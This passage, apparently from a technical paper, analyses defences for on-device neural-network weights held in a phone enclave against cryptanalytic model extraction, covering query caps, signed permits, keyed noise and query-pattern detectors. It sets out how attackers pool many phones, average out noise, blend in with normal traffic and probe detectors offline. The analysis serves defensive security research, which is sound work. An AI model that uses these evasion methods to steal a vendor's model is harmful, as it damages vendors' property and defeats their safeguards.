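A daily limit also needs a clock, and the owner can set the phone's clock forward. A timer inside the protected hardware may stop when the phone is off, so the enclave cannot always measure how much time has passed. It could get signed time from a server, but the limit would then depend on a connection. A lifetime cap needs no clock, but it suits a camera app poorly because a year of legitimate use at two hours a day comes to 79 million queries. That exceeds every count in the first table except the four largest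 label-only ones.

As a compromise, the vendor's server can issue signed permits, each good for a fixed number of queries. The phone can work offline until its permits run out. The server can also track how many queries each device has used, even after the owner reinstalls the app, if the permits are tied to the hardware rather than the installation. Users who spend weeks offline would need large permits, which an attacker could also request.

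An attacker can defeat a per-device limit by using several devices. Every copy of the app contains the same weights, so the attacker can combine answers from different phones. Most of the work is also easy to split. Finding a bend by repeated halving takes perhaps 40 queries in sequence, but different phones can look for different bends at the same time. Under a cap of 1,000 queries a day per phone, the 100,480-parameter extraction takes eight years with one phone and a month with 100. The LeNet-5 attack at one query a second falls from 66 years to eight months. At an assumed $200 each, the 100 phones cost $20,000, which a serious competitor might consider cheap. Permits tied to accounts would be weaker still, because opening another account can be free.

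Pooling queries across phones also weakens noise that the enclave computes from each input and a secret key. If each phone has its own key, 100 phones give 100 independent errors for the same input, and averaging makes the error ten times smaller. The vendor can put the same key in every phone, but then anyone who extracts it from one enclave can subtract the noise from every phone's outputs.

### Recognizing an attack from its queries

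A vendor can also inspect the contents of queries. Cryptanalytic extraction produces groups of nearly identical inputs because it measures slopes over tiny distances. Noman and colleagues describe steps of about 0.00001 and 0.000001 in the original attack. Random inputs also look nothing like photographs. The enclave can reject negative values where it expects the output of a ReLU.

A stricter check would require the owner to supply the original picture along with the activations. The enclave would then rerun the open layers on a random 1% of queries and compare the results. An attacker sending thousands of invented vectors would almost certainly fail this check. Shen and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 36 times, at which the check would add about 36% to the average running time. The check limits the attacker to activations that some real input produces, but it doesn't stop an owner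 from recording ordinary ones.

The enclave's memory limits how much query history it can check. A million past vectors of 512 values take 512 MB at one byte per value, eight times the memory of the HiKey960 board's enclave. Storing an 8-byte fingerprint of each vector instead takes 8 MB. Fingerprints catch exact repeats but miss an input that differs in its seventh digit, unless the enclave rounds inputs before taking the fingerprint. Rounding too coarsely gives different inputs from honest users the same fingerprint.

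Honest use also triggers alarms. A phone on a tripod sends thousands of almost identical frames, which resemble the probes used to measure a slope. If a detector wrongly flags one honest query in 1,000, a person who makes 1,000 queries a day has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm each day. Judging whole users instead of single queries doesn't solve this. Suppose a vendor has a million users, 100 of whom are thieves, and a test that catches 99% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test flags 99 thieves and about 10,000 honest customers. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users is a thief, which is hardly enough evidence to shut down a customer's app.

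Detectors miss attacks for several reasons. An attacker who trains a copy on ordinary photographs sends the kind of query the product was made for. An attacker with many phones can send each one only a small part of the attack and mix it with normal traffic. Detectors also miss behavior that their measurements don't capture. In *ADAGE*, for example, repeated queries never raise the estimated risk.

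Rounding can even help the attacker avoid detection, because the attack on rounded outputs spreads its probes widely, so a search for near-copies is less likely to find them. Unlike a cloud customer, a device owner can also test the detector on a spare phone, with no connection to the vendor, until they know what sets it off.
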